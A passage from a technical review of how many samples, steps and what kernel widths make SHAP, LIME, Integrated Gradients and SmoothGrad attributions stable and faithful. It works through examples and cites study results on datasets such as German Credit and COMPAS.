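$$n = \left(\frac{2}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.15^2 + 0.15^2) = 450$$

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses the same formula with 1.96 in place of 2, which gives 432 draws, and suggests adding a buffer, for example 10%.

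Even with the buffer, 450 draws is a minimum. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, the gap measured after 450 draws will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, and the analyst needs about 900 draws for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The pilot's estimate of the gap is also uncertain. If the true gap is 0.01, the analyst needs 1,800 draws just to put it at two standard errors.

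Other statements about the same applicant need very different numbers of draws.

| Statement | Condition | Draws per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Employment history raised the predicted risk | 0.12 is at least two standard errors above zero | 7 |
| Employment history mattered more than savings | The gap of 0.02 is at least two standard errors | 450 |
| Employment history added 0.12, give or take 0.01 | Two standard errors are at most 0.01 | 900 |

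The pilot run is enough to establish the first statement, since the estimate of 0.12 is eight standard errors above zero after 100 draws. A letter that lists reasons without ranking them may therefore require no further computation, but naming a main reason may require a lot more.

Covert and Lee use a more general rule, stopping when the largest standard deviation among the estimates is a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) also compares the largest standard error with this gap. The rule is convenient because the analyst doesn't have to specify a statement, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the features. At a 1% threshold, if the attributions range from −0.10 to 0.20, the program stops at a standard error of 0.003, which is enough to separate 0.12 from 0.10 but not 0.102 from 0.100. If two features have exactly the same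 target, no number of draws will separate them, and the analyst should report a tie.

KernelSHAP uses the same coalitions for every feature, so the errors of two attributions may be related. The standard error of their difference then has to include their covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_i, \hat\phi_j)$$

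If drawing enough samples takes too much compute, a better sampling method can reduce the number needed. Covert and Lee paired each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out, and found that the estimates converged significantly faster.

The reruns in the last step check the calculation. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it also reproduces the same error each time. If results from new seeds differ by more than the standard error predicts, the calculation has missed a source of randomness, such as background rows redrawn in each run. Five reruns give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the analyst should report all of them instead of choosing one for its result.

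### Stopping as soon as the answer looks clear

Goldwasser and Hooker warn that checking the ranking after every 50 draws and stopping at the first clear result makes errors more frequent than the test's stated error rate, because each check is another opportunity to mistake noise for a real difference.

One remedy, SPRT-SHAP, uses a sequential test. It compares how well the draws fit each possible order, and it remains valid however often the program checks. The other, StableSHAP, uses an ordinary test, but when it can't separate two features, it discards their draws and makes a new set of the size given by the formula above.

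Goldwasser and Hooker tested StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP on neural networks for five datasets, explaining 30 inputs from each dataset 50 times. They used the most common ranking across the runs as the reference, which is reasonable because these estimators' errors nearly average out. Whenever the methods reached a result within their budget, the share of runs with an error stayed within the chosen limit of 10% or 20%. SPRT-SHAP was more conservative and rarely confirmed the full order of the top five features. StableSHAP used its draws more efficiently. In one case from a census dataset, it used only the initial 100 draws for marital status, which led by a wide margin, and used the rest for features that were harder to separate.

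They also applied their test to finished SHAP runs. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at a 5% error rate. An analyst who named the top feature as the main reason for the prediction in those cases would not have had enough evidence, though it may have been correct in some of them.

### Integration steps and the completeness check

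The numerical error of Integrated Gradients comes from its step size, so changing the random seed will not reveal it. The usual check is whether the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input, a property called completeness.

Take $f(x) = x^2$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The slope at a point $\alpha$ on the path is $2\alpha$. If the program divides the path into $m$ steps and uses the slope at the right end of each one, it returns

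$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{2k}{m} = \frac{m+1}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

The correct total is $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, so the sum overshoots by $1/m$. The error is 2% with 50 steps and 1% with 100. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give exactly 1 for this function, even with a single step, so checking which rule the software uses is worthwhile before increasing the number of steps.

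A failed check shows that something is wrong, but a passed check does not prove that each attribution is accurate, because the errors can cancel. For

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. With one step and the right-end rule, the program returns 2 and −2. These also add up to 0, so the check passes perfectly although both attributions are twice as large as they should be.

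A safer test is to double the number of steps and compare the attributions one by one. Going from 50 to 100 steps changes the first attribution from 1.02 to 1.01, a change of 0.01, and the remaining error is also 0.01. For KernelSHAP, the completeness check can't help choose a sample count, because the regression forces the attributions to add up to the right total and even a very small sample passes.

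For some models, a mathematical bound gives the number of steps in advance. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) gives such a bound for Shapley values in product games, where each coalition's value is a product of one factor per feature. It compares the number of integration points the bound selects with the smallest number that kept the error within one millionth in the experiments. Finding that smallest number requires the exact Shapley values, so the user has to rely on the bound for a new input.

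### How S-LIME sets its own sample size

Random error in LIME can change which features appear in the explanation as well as the size of their attributions. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) notes that a feature may appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) reports 100 LIME runs on one case from a breast cancer dataset, each using 1,000 altered copies of the case. Only three features ranked in the top five in every run.

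LIME often selects features one at a time, adding whichever is most correlated with the part of the predictions that the features already chosen leave unexplained. At each step, S-LIME takes the two best candidates, with correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and tests whether a fresh set of copies would put them in the same order. It accepts the leading candidate if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

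where $n$ is the number of copies, $s^2$ is the variance of the difference per copy, and $Z_\alpha$ is the threshold for the chosen error rate, 1.645 for 5%. The factor 2 is there because both the current set and the fresh set contain noise. If the test fails, the program calculates a new sample size,

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the value the test actually reached, and starts again with that many copies. If 1,000 copies give a value of 0.8, for example, the next attempt uses about 4,200. When the calculated size exceeds a maximum set by the user, the program does one last run at the maximum without testing.

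Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the breast cancer case, the average index for the top five features rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME, which could use up to 10,000 copies. The remaining disagreement came from two features with almost equal effects. The improvement was much larger for a network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 features. With up to 100,000 copies, S-LIME raised the index for the top five from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

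These experiments show that S-LIME can stabilise the list of features, but they cover only a few cases. S-LIME also tests only the top two candidates and does not correct for the number of tests. Goldwasser and Hooker corrected for this by dividing the permitted error among the selection steps. Their version kept the error rate to 8% or less, but on two of the five datasets it could not confirm the top five features. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear model with a few features may not describe a network like the sepsis model well, however many copies LIME uses.

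The model must make a prediction for every altered copy, so an explanation that uses 5,000 copies takes thousands of times as much computation as the decision it explains. Stadler and colleagues point out that many copies land so far from the input that their weight is close to zero, so their predictions barely affect the result. They propose using methods from experimental design to choose the copies instead of drawing them at random.

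### Credible intervals for attributions

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put a range around each attribution. Their programs, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the model's output for each altered copy as a linear function of the features plus a random error, and give more weight to copies that LIME or SHAP would weight heavily. They start with vague assumptions about the attributions and update them with the model's outputs to get a probability distribution for each attribution. If the assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval contains the attribution with 95% probability.

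For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on rearrests, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, being female was clearly the most important feature. An analyst who saw only LIME's single number for each feature from the 100-copy run could have reported a different feature as most important, with no sign that the order was uncertain.

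The programs can also estimate how many more copies an interval needs. After a pilot run with $S$ copies, the number still to draw is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of the copies, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper describes $W$ as the width of the interval, but the formula treats $W/z$ as one standard deviation, so $W$ is really the distance from the centre to either end. Entering the full width would leave the user with about a quarter of the copies they need. With 200 pilot copies, $s^2 = 0.05$, $\bar\pi = 0.2$ and $W = 0.05$, the formula asks for about 1,340 more.

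Slack and colleagues tested the intervals without a ground-truth explanation by checking how often a 95% interval from 100 copies contained the estimate from 10,000 copies. Across their tabular and image datasets, it did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP. The intervals are therefore a good guide to the error in a short run, although BayesSHAP's can be somewhat too narrow.

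In that study, images of the same handwritten digit needed very different numbers of copies, from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision tested and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. Any single number for the whole dataset would be too large for some images and too small for others. Choosing copies where the linear fit is most uncertain can reduce the number needed. On photographs of French bulldogs, a measure of the explanation's error stabilised within a couple of hundred model queries when copies were chosen this way, compared with more than 1,000 when they were chosen at random.

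A narrow interval shows only that more copies would change little under the same settings.

### Background rows and disagreement between SHAP runs

Background rows sampled from a larger population also produce sampling error. SHAP with independent replacement averages over the rows, so an analyst can estimate the standard error from a single set. The analyst computes the attributions against each row separately, then divides the standard deviation of each feature's attributions by the square root of the number of rows. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 with 100 rows and 0.0075 with 1,600. To compare two features, the analyst should calculate the difference between their attributions for each row and then find the standard error of those differences, because both attributions use the same rows.

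The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 rows of background data, which prompted an early test by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 intensive care admissions to predict death in hospital, then explained its predictions for another 13,476 admissions, using 100 random backgrounds of each size. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the total variance of the attributions for age from 153 to 11, and for heart rate from 27 to 5. The features' exact ranks remained less stable than their approximate ranks, especially in the middle of the ranking.

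Yuan and colleagues recommended using as many rows as the budget allows and timing a pilot run with 100 rows, since running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Their study covers one dataset and one network and doesn't identify how many rows are enough. Its rankings also sum attributions over thousands of patients, which smooths out much of the noise in a single patient's explanation.

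*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* examined single explanations on a larger scale, with four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (which combines many small trees), a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a more complex neural network for tabular data. It ran SHAP on each test case with five seeds and 100 background rows, then compared all ten pairs of runs. It used up to 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition for the three datasets with at most ten features, so differences between KernelSHAP runs on those datasets should come from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so the program used only some of them, and the seed did not fully control which ones.

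The study used three measures of disagreement: the straight-line distance between two sets of attributions, one minus the Jaccard index for their top three features, and a measure based on rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. To judge whether a difference was large, the study simulated random explanations. For distances, it divided a fixed total of attribution at random among the features, and for rankings, it randomly shuffled a shared order to a limited degree. Varying the amount of randomness gave a reference band for each measure, and the study counted how often the disagreement between two runs exceeded the band's lower end.

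For distance, the share of pairs above the band rounded to 0% in every case. For the top three features, the lower end of the band was below the smallest possible change, so the share is how often the two runs had different top threes. The results for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows were as follows.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
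| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

In Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious late payment, even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, compared with 4.4% for German Credit and 5.9% for Diabetes. A confident prediction could still have an unstable explanation. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This was an extreme case, since the median German Credit applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

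According to the study, rankings reveal instability that distance misses. That is right for readers who see only a ranked list, but both measures have weaknesses. The distance band assumes a total attribution of 0.4 for every case. With ten features, its lower end is about 0.125. That is more than ten times the average distance between a random-background run on Give Me Some Credit and the result with all the training rows, so a distance below it is little evidence of stability. The top-three measure counts a swap between two nearly equal features as a full change. A standard error for the gap between the features would show whether a swap reflects a near tie or a sample that is too small.

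Using more rows made the top threes differ less often. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the share fell to 0% with all 313 training rows. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks with all 790 rows. Using every row removes the randomness in choosing rows, so the remaining differences probably come from sampling coalitions, and the analyst would need to sample more coalitions instead.

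Summarising the background with K-Means, which replaces each group of similar rows with one typical row, appears to need less computation and gave much more consistent results across seeds. But it also changes the quantity being estimated, and the typical rows may combine values that never occur together. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the explanation based on the full training data, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows. The comparison is most reliable for trees, because some of the neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs. Agreement between reruns is therefore not enough to justify a K-Means background, and the analyst should check at least a few explanations against ones that use the full background, or as many rows as is practical.

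Computing time is a constraint for large batches. One run over the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. But that averages less than ten seconds per case, so a lender explaining one refusal could do five runs in under a minute, or one run with 1,600 rows in less than three minutes. To monitor all 9,000 cases routinely, the lender could repeat the explanations for a random subset and use the spread across repeats to estimate the error in the rest.

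## Choosing the kernel width, where fidelity and stability conflict

LIME's kernel width sets how far an altered copy can be from the input and still affect the explanation, so the explanation describes how the model behaves within about that distance. An applicant who could pay off a tenth of their debt needs to know how the model responds to small changes, while an auditor may want to know how the model treats debt across most of the lender's customers.

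As the kernel width approaches zero, LIME's coefficients approach the model's gradient, if it has one. Stadler and colleagues point out that the gradient is the most accurate linear description at the input itself but may misrepresent how the features affect the prediction at realistic distances from it, because a complex model's output is often ragged.

The same width also gives different weights under different formulas. With a width of 0.3, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.06 under the formula from Ribeiro and colleagues given earlier, 0.25 under $e^{-d^2/2\kappa^2}$, which Stadler and colleagues give as LIME's default, and 0.43 under $e^{-d^2/kw}$, which appears in *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020). The calculations below use the default formula, in which the width $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of a normal curve. Distances are in standard deviations of the features.

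LIME's default width is $\frac{3}{4}\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features. Distances between points also grow with $\sqrt{m}$, so a typical copy keeps a weight of about 0.41 however many features there are, and the default describes a broad region around the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) is therefore right in substance that this width "cannot be regarded as truly local". Its argument is that the width exceeds 1 for two or more features, but that comparison isn't decisive because distances grow at the same rate.

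### Why a narrow kernel fits better but varies more

A linear model usually fits better in a smaller neighbourhood because a smooth curve looks straighter over a shorter stretch. Visani and colleagues base this on Taylor's theorem, which bounds a tangent's error in terms of the distance from the point where it touches the curve. They explain the loss of stability in smaller neighbourhoods with a standard regression result, that a slope is harder to estimate when the feature's values lie close together. If the model's output is ragged, a small bump between two nearby copies tilts the fitted line much more than the same bump between two distant ones.

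A narrow kernel also leaves fewer copies with any influence. A common measure of how many copies effectively count is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of copy $i$. Suppose LIME draws 5,000 copies around an input with 16 features, varying each feature independently by one standard deviation. The default width of 3 leaves the equivalent of about 4,600 copies. A width of 1 leaves about 500, and a width of 0.5 leaves 1.4, which cannot determine 16 coefficients. An analyst who needs a narrow neighbourhood should draw the copies closer to the input.

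Fidelity and stability tend to conflict, but not always. If the model is very smooth and has only one or two features, narrowing the kernel may reduce stability only slightly, because the model's departures from the straight line also shrink.

LIME's default settings add a separate distortion through a ridge penalty, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful for noisy data but that LIME's data contain no noise, since the model itself produces every output. The penalty has the most effect when the weights are small, as they are with a narrow kernel. With 1,000 copies of one feature and the default penalty of 1, LIME recovers more than 99% of a straight line's true slope at a width of 0.75, about 50% at 0.1 and 11% at 0.05. An analyst who narrows the kernel without turning off the penalty could mistake this shrinkage for evidence that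 a feature has little local effect.

### Why neither stability nor fidelity is enough

An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input would be perfectly stable but carry no information about the model. Real explainers can come close to this. For example, the output of the model $f(t) = t^2$ rises equally on both sides of $t = 0$, so the best-fitting line there is flat at every kernel width. With enough copies, every rerun returns a slope close to zero, even though any change in $t$ raises the output. R², the share of output variation the line accounts for, is also zero.

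*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, runs LIME ten times per case with different seeds. It treats a stability close to 1 as a sign that LIME has found a good local linear approximation, but the flat line shows that a stable explanation can still fit badly. The study also measures R², which would expose the problem in a single case, but averages it over all the test cases. An average of 0.9 could come from nine perfect fits and one with an R² of 0.

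A high R² can mislead too, because a linear model with enough coefficients can fit a handful of copies exactly. A user could detect this by calculating R² on copies that LIME did not use for the fit. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, warn that LIME can overfit to a small number of copies, and they know of no LIME implementation that sets some aside for this check. A good fit may also cover a neighbourhood too small to include any change of practical interest.

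### How OptiLIME chooses a width

OptiLIME lets the user request a level of fidelity and then looks for the width that gives the most stability at that level.

1. The user chooses the requested R², written $\tilde R^2$.
2. The program runs LIME at several random widths and records the R² of each fit.
3. It gives each width a score, which is $R^2$ if the fit is at or below the requested level and $2\tilde R^2 - R^2$ if it is above. With 0.9 requested, fits of 0.85 and 0.95 both score 0.85, and the highest possible score is 0.9, for a fit of exactly 0.9.
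4. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each new width to try from the results so far, to find the width with the highest score.
5. It repeats LIME at that width and reports two stability indices.

The indices come from the group's earlier paper, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). The variables stability index (VSI) measures how far repeated runs select the same features. The coefficients stability index (CSI) measures how far they give the same feature statistically equal coefficients. Both range from 0 to 1. If two nearly tied features alternate in last place among those selected, VSI falls but CSI can stay high. If every run selects the same features but gives them very different coefficients, CSI falls and VSI stays high. The paper keeps the indices separate so that the user can see which problem has occurred.

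Visani and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem with one feature. They generated 100 points from the curve $y = x\sin(x) + 10$, kept 20 at random, and fitted a fifth-degree polynomial as the model. As the width grew, R² fell and CSI rose, apart from some random variation. Monotonic S-shaped curves fitted these trends closely, with average errors of 0.005 for R² and 0.026 for CSI. For one point, with a target of 0.9, the search returned a width of 0.296. Stadler and colleagues later examined the same problem by eye and judged that the default width was unsuitable, that 0.5 still took in too much of the curve's bend, and that about 0.25 was reasonable.

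The second test used NHANES I, a health survey with 79 features for 14,407 people, and an XGBoost model of their risk of death over 20 years. Visani and colleagues explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people, again requesting an R² of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for the 49-year-old. OptiLIME used a narrower kernel for the 49-year-old, and that explanation was less stable. Each search took two to two and a half minutes on a laptop, which would be a serious drawback for a lender that explains thousands of refusals.

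Part of the gap between the two people's age effects, 3.56 and 0.79, may come from the different kernel widths, which make the effects describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. To compare people, an analyst should explain both at the same width. The theoretical argument also assumes that the model is differentiable, but the output of XGBoost's trees changes in steps and may be constant within a small enough neighbourhood.

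With OptiLIME, the user chooses a target R² instead of a kernel width, and Visani and colleagues justify 0.9 only by calling it a reasonable level. An R² target is easier to discuss than a kernel width, but it still has to suit the purpose. A line with a low R² may be accurate enough for a loan applicant if the model's output varies by 0.1 percentage points in the neighbourhood. If the output varies by 40 points, even a line with an R² of 0.9 can have a typical error of several points.

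### Two widths with the same fidelity and opposite signs

OptiLIME's search relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens, which is not true of every model. Consider

$$f(t) = t^3 - t$$

at $t = 0$, with evenly spread copies weighted by a normal curve of standard deviation $s$. The weighted averages of $t^2$, $t^4$ and $t^6$ are $s^2$, $3s^4$ and $15s^6$, so the fitted slope and its R² are

$$\text{slope} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1, \qquad R^2 = \frac{9s^4 - 6s^2 + 1}{15s^4 - 6s^2 + 1}$$

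R² starts at 1 for a very narrow kernel, falls to 0 at a width of about 0.58, where the fitted line is flat, and then rises towards 0.6 as the kernel widens further. The line's typical error, in the units of the output, is $\sqrt{6}\,s^3$, where $s$ is the kernel width.

| Requested R² | Width | Slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.89 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
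| 0.5 | 0.43 | −0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | +4.45 | 6.0 |

If the user requests 0.5, two widths match exactly, and their slopes have opposite signs. OptiLIME scores both the same, so the result of the search could depend on which widths it tries first. Visani and colleagues describe the goal as the largest matching width, which would be 1.35, with a slope of +4.45. Both slopes are correct for their own neighbourhoods, since the output falls as $t$ increases near zero and rises with $t$ over a wider range. But the slope at 1.35 has the wrong sign for somebody who wants to know about small changes.

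Requiring an R² of 0.9 avoids the problem for this function but not for all functions. For $f(t) = t - 1.5\sin t$ at zero, R² is 0.9 at a width of about 0.46, where the slope is −0.35. It reaches 0.9 again at about 3.2, where the slope is +0.99, and stays above 0.9 at all larger widths, so there is no widest kernel that fits at least that well. A credit model could behave like this if its predicted risk rose with debt overall but fell over a short range.

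A simple fix is to start with a narrow kernel, widen it gradually and stop the first time R² falls to the requested level. For the cubic function and a requested R² of 0.5, this gives a width of 0.43. Recording the slope at each step also shows whether its sign changes at larger widths.

### Adding prior knowledge

Instead of searching for a width, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, tried to make the result depend less on it. BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a prior, an estimate of the attributions that the user supplies beforehand. For one feature and copies of equal weight, the result is

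$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior attribution, $\hat\beta$ is LIME's estimate from $n$ copies of weight $w$, $\lambda$ is the number of copies the prior counts for, and $\alpha$ is higher the more closely the model's outputs follow a line.

Suppose LIME gives employment history an attribution of 0.10 with a narrow kernel and 0.50 with a wide one, using 400 copies for each. The prior is 0.30 and counts as much as 200 copies, $\alpha$ is 1, and the weight is 0.1 for the narrow kernel and 0.8 for the wide one. BayLIME then gives 0.27 with the narrow kernel and 0.42 with the wide one. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.16, even though the model has not changed. With the narrow kernel, five-sixths of the result comes from the prior.

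To measure robustness, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of widths from a plausible range and calculated

$$R = \operatorname{median}\left(\frac{\lVert h(L_1) - h(L_2)\rVert}{\lvert L_1 - L_2\rvert}\right)$$

where $h(L)$ is the list of attributions at width $L$. A lower value means that the explanation changes less as the width changes. They used a large sample, such as 1,000 copies, to limit random error. LIME and BayLIME without prior knowledge had similar values, and BayLIME was clearly more robust with an informative prior.

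This measure can miss the changes that matter most to a reader, such as a change in the slope's sign. For the cubic function, $R$ is 3.6 for widths between 0.5 and 0.7 and 7.8 for widths between 1.2 and 1.4, so the first range counts as more robust. Yet the slope changes from −0.25 to +0.47 within that range, while it stays positive throughout the second.

Zhao and colleagues argue that because the prior doesn't depend on the kernel, it makes the result more robust. In their robustness experiment, however, the prior was the average of earlier LIME explanations of similar cases, which also required a kernel width. The prior therefore depends on that earlier choice, and reusing the explanations doesn't justify it.

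A prior from an independent source is more persuasive. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues explained image classifiers containing a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. The prior came from a program that searches models for backdoors. The overlap between the highlighted area and the planted pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one type of attack, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. These gains are small, but they come from cases where the researchers knew what had caused the misclassification. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

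### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues proved a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error any simple model, such as a line, can achieve when approximating the model being explained over its whole range of inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, it has a worst-case error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood.

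The cubic function illustrates this for inputs between −1 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error over that range has a slope of −1/4, and that error is 1/4. Any line that fits well near zero must therefore be off by at least 1/4 somewhere in the range. The tangent at zero, which has a slope of −1, is off by 1 at both ends.

The theorem doesn't determine which neighbourhood to use, and it doesn't apply if the model itself is linear, because $d$ is then zero. It does rule out looking for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood, which Han and colleagues call futile. Comparing the R² of two kernel widths has the same problem, because each fit is scored in its own neighbourhood. A narrow kernel can score higher because the model is easier to fit there.

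The same dependence affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy, then changed the features that each explanation ranked least important. An explanation did well if this barely changed the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When they added small random noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. An analyst who tests an explanation should therefore use the kind and size of change that the reader cares about.

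### Whether smoothing costs fidelity

Researchers who study gradient explanations have a similar dispute. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, and the size of the noise has the same role as the kernel width. For the cubic function at zero, the average gradient is $3s^2 - 1$, the same slope that the weighted fit gave.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found that smoothing can improve fidelity and make explanations steadier at the same time. Their two measures are

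$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi(x) - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(x)\rVert$$

Infidelity (INFD) is the average squared error from using the attributions $\phi$ to predict how the output responds to a change $I$ in the input. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$. It compares explanations of nearby inputs, whereas the stability measures for LIME compare reruns on the same input. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation gets a perfect max-sensitivity of zero.

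In one example with two features, $a$ and $b$, the gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow strips. At the input (20, 11.9), the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ has no effect. Yet raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2 and hardly changes between neighbouring inputs.

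On images of handwritten digits, smoothing cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On small colour photographs, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

Yeh and colleagues also proved that the infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby. $C_1$ is small when the model's responses vary much less from place to place than the explanation's errors, and $C_2$ is small when those errors have different signs and cancel out. Smoothing is then likely to help. The paper requires $C_1$ to be at most about 0.71, but the bound is only meaningful below 0.25, because the denominator is otherwise zero or negative. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2019) asked whether anyone could estimate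 the two constants in practice, and how the choice of kernel affects the two measures. Without such estimates, the theorem explains why smoothing can work but doesn't tell a user how much to apply.

By contrast, Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, found that more smoothing always reduced fidelity. They trained two networks on separate halves of a large image collection and compared the networks' explanations for the same pictures. Smoothing doubled the overlap between the 500 pixels with the strongest gradients in each network, from 0.061 to 0.122, though the two sets still had little in common. They measured the loss of fidelity as the distance between the smoothed and the original gradient, which is zero without smoothing, so smoothing could never have improved fidelity on this measure.

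The cubic function shows how both findings can be correct. Suppose the user wants to predict the effect of random changes in $t$ with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Noise | Smoothed gradient | Distance from original gradient | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.71 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | +2 | 3 | 1.36 |

The smoothed gradient moves further from the original with every increase in noise. Infidelity falls until the noise matches the size of the changes the user wants to predict, and then rises. Once the noise exceeds 0.71, the smoothed gradient predicts those changes worse than the original one. Smoothing therefore reduces fidelity if the user wants the gradient at the exact input, but a moderate amount improves it if the user wants to predict larger changes. Ye and Farnia also suggest favouring fidelity when debugging a misclassification,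 and stability when using a network to learn about the phenomenon it was trained on.

### Fitting something other than a line

The conflict arises partly because LIME fits a linear model. HF-LIME, a recent method introduced in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, fits a non-linear model instead and reduced the average prediction error by 64.8% compared with LIME across several datasets, models and kernel widths. For a random forest on a diabetes dataset, the error at a width of 0.1 fell from 0.072 to 0.009. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* calls HF-LIME's explanations the most stable because their error stays low at every width, but this is evidence of fidelity and doesn't show whether reruns agree.

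A more flexible model can remove the dependence on the width if it has the right form. A fit with a cubic term would recover $t^3 - t$ exactly at any width, and the change of sign would disappear. The reader would have to interpret a curve instead of one number per feature, which may be too much for someone reading a refusal letter but is reasonable for an engineer.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also changes the type of local model, and it sensibly scores fidelity, stability and regularity separately. Regularity is the average similarity between an explanation and those of neighbouring inputs. The paper measures similarity by the angle between the lists of attributions, so (0.1, 0.2) and (1, 2) count as identical. An analyst who needs to know how large an effect is should therefore also compare the sizes of the attributions.

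### A procedure for setting the width

An analyst can set the width from the changes that the explanation has to cover, and then use fidelity and stability as checks.

1. Write down the changes in real units. An applicant might be able to reduce their debt by up to €4,000. If debt has a standard deviation of €8,000, that is a distance of 0.5.
2. Choose which features to vary. Distances add up across features, so letting all 16 vary can leave almost no copies nearby. If the applicant can only change debt and income, the analyst can hold the others fixed and say so next to the result.
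3. Convert the distance into a width. With the default formula, a width of 0.25 gives a copy at distance 0.5 a weight of 0.14. Record the formula, the scaling of the features and the distribution of the copies together with the number.
4. Turn off the ridge penalty and calculate the effective number of copies. With two features, a width of 0.25 and 5,000 copies, it is about 570. Then rerun LIME with new seeds and draw more copies if the results differ too much for the statement the explanation has to support.
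5. Measure the fit on fresh copies from the same neighbourhood, using both R² and the typical error in the units of the output. Check the error against the size of effect that would matter to the reader.
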